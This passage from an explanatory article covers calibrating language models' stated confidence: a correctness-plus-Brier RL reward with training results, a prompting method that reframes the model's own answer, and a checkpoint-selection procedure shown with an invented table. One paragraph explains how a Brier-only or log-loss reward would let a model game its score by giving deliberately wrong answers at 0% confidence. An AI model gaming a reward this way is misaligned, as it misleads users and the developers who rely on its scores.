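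The model was moderately calibrated on new kinds of questions. On problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than its token probabilities (0.374) or a constant guess (0.341). On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than a constant guess (0.153) and worse than its token probabilities (0.104). The labels were also crude, because an easy problem such as 10 × 10 got the same low confidence as other two-digit multiplications.

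Lin and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be a more principled approach. *Beyond Binary Rewards* takes it. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

which is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

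$$p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On the 70/30 question, answering A with 70% confidence gets an average reward of 0.49, while answering B with 30% confidence gets 0.09.

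The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. Rewarding only correctness doesn't discourage a model from claiming to be certain when it isn't. With only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Combining the correctness reward with log loss instead of the Brier score also encourages deliberately wrong answers. If the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1.

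The researchers trained the base Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model couldn't always know the answer. They ran a second experiment with math problems and tested both sets of models on other tasks.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
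|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | none (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

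The added reward almost eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar tasks, it roughly halved ECE compared with the correctness reward, but ECE stayed above 0.2, which is still poor. On those tasks, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

The stated analysis of uncertainty made HotpotQA replies longer, at 249 tokens on average against 92. Telling the trained model to skip the analysis cut this to 113 tokens and raised ECE only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty barely improved its calibration, with an ECE of 0.34. Most of the calibration gain therefore came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this reward by also using the confidence that a model states about its reasoning.

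This reward applies to stated confidence, so it doesn't prevent token probabilities from becoming extreme. For someone reading the reply, that matters less.

### Asking as if someone else had answered

Developers who can't retrain a model can change how they ask for its confidence. Since models are more confident in answers presented as their own, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking whether it is correct, which requires one extra query. In their MMLU test, this lowered the average ECE of six instruct models from 0.288 to 0.190 when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", from 0.608 to 0.429 when it was stated as a percentage, and from 0.501 to 0.240 when it was expressed as a phrase.

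The improvement is real but doesn't make these scores informative. When one option in four is right, always replying "25%" would give a Brier score of 0.188. After the change, the models scored 0.208, 0.352 and 0.181. Only the phrases, at 0.181, beat the constant reply, and the difference is slight. Much of the gain probably came from lowering confidence in every answer, which adjusting a temperature could also do.

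### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer can avoid the worst damage without a new training method by choosing the checkpoint more carefully. Developers usually choose either the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss or the one with the highest-rated answers. Berta and colleagues instead select the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, because calibration is easier to repair later than a lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The following procedure adds a measure of sample quality to their method.

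1. After every epoch, save a checkpoint and record the quality of its answers (preferably from blind human comparisons), its held-out log loss, and its Brier score and ECE on factual questions from outside the training data.
2. Discard any checkpoint that another one beats on all four measures.
3. Fit a temperature for each remaining checkpoint on a separate set of factual questions.
4. Measure the Brier score and ECE again on new questions, then choose.

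The table shows an invented example in which every factual question has two options.

| Epoch | Answers preferred to the reference | Held-out log loss | Brier score | ECE | Brier score, recalibrated | ECE, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.22 | 0.180 | 0.050 | – | – |
| 2 | 36% | 1.18 | 0.171 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 45% | 1.23 | 0.179 | 0.095 | 0.171 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 52% | 1.70 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.047 |
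| 16 | 50% | 2.20 | 0.265 | 0.255 | – | – |

Epoch 2 beats epoch 1 on every measure, and epoch 8 beats epoch 16, which leaves epochs 2, 4 and 8 as candidates. Before recalibration, epoch 4 has twice the expected calibration error of epoch 2. Afterwards the two errors are almost equal, because nearly all of epoch 4's extra error was overconfidence, which a temperature of 1.7 removes. Readers also prefer epoch 4's answers more often.

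The epoch 8 model gives the best answers, and its ECE looks acceptable after recalibration. But its Brier score is still 0.014 worse than the epoch 4 model's because it is worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer of a story-writing tool might accept that in exchange for seven more points of preference, but epoch 4 is the better choice for a medical assistant.

The second step can discard a good checkpoint, because recalibration sometimes reverses the ranking of two epochs, as in the *Post-Hoc Reversal* experiments. Fitting a temperature takes little computation, so a cautious developer could do it for every checkpoint before discarding any. With only 1,000 factual questions, differences as small as those between epochs 2 and 4 after recalibration would be noise. Testing on new questions in the last step matters because the best of several noisy scores is usually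 partly luck.

If the system will show users a stated confidence, the developer should score that too, because a temperature fitted to token probabilities doesn't change what the model writes. If no checkpoint is good enough on both counts, adding more example answers is a better next step than training for more epochs, because fresh data lowered held-out loss in Baseten's experiments.
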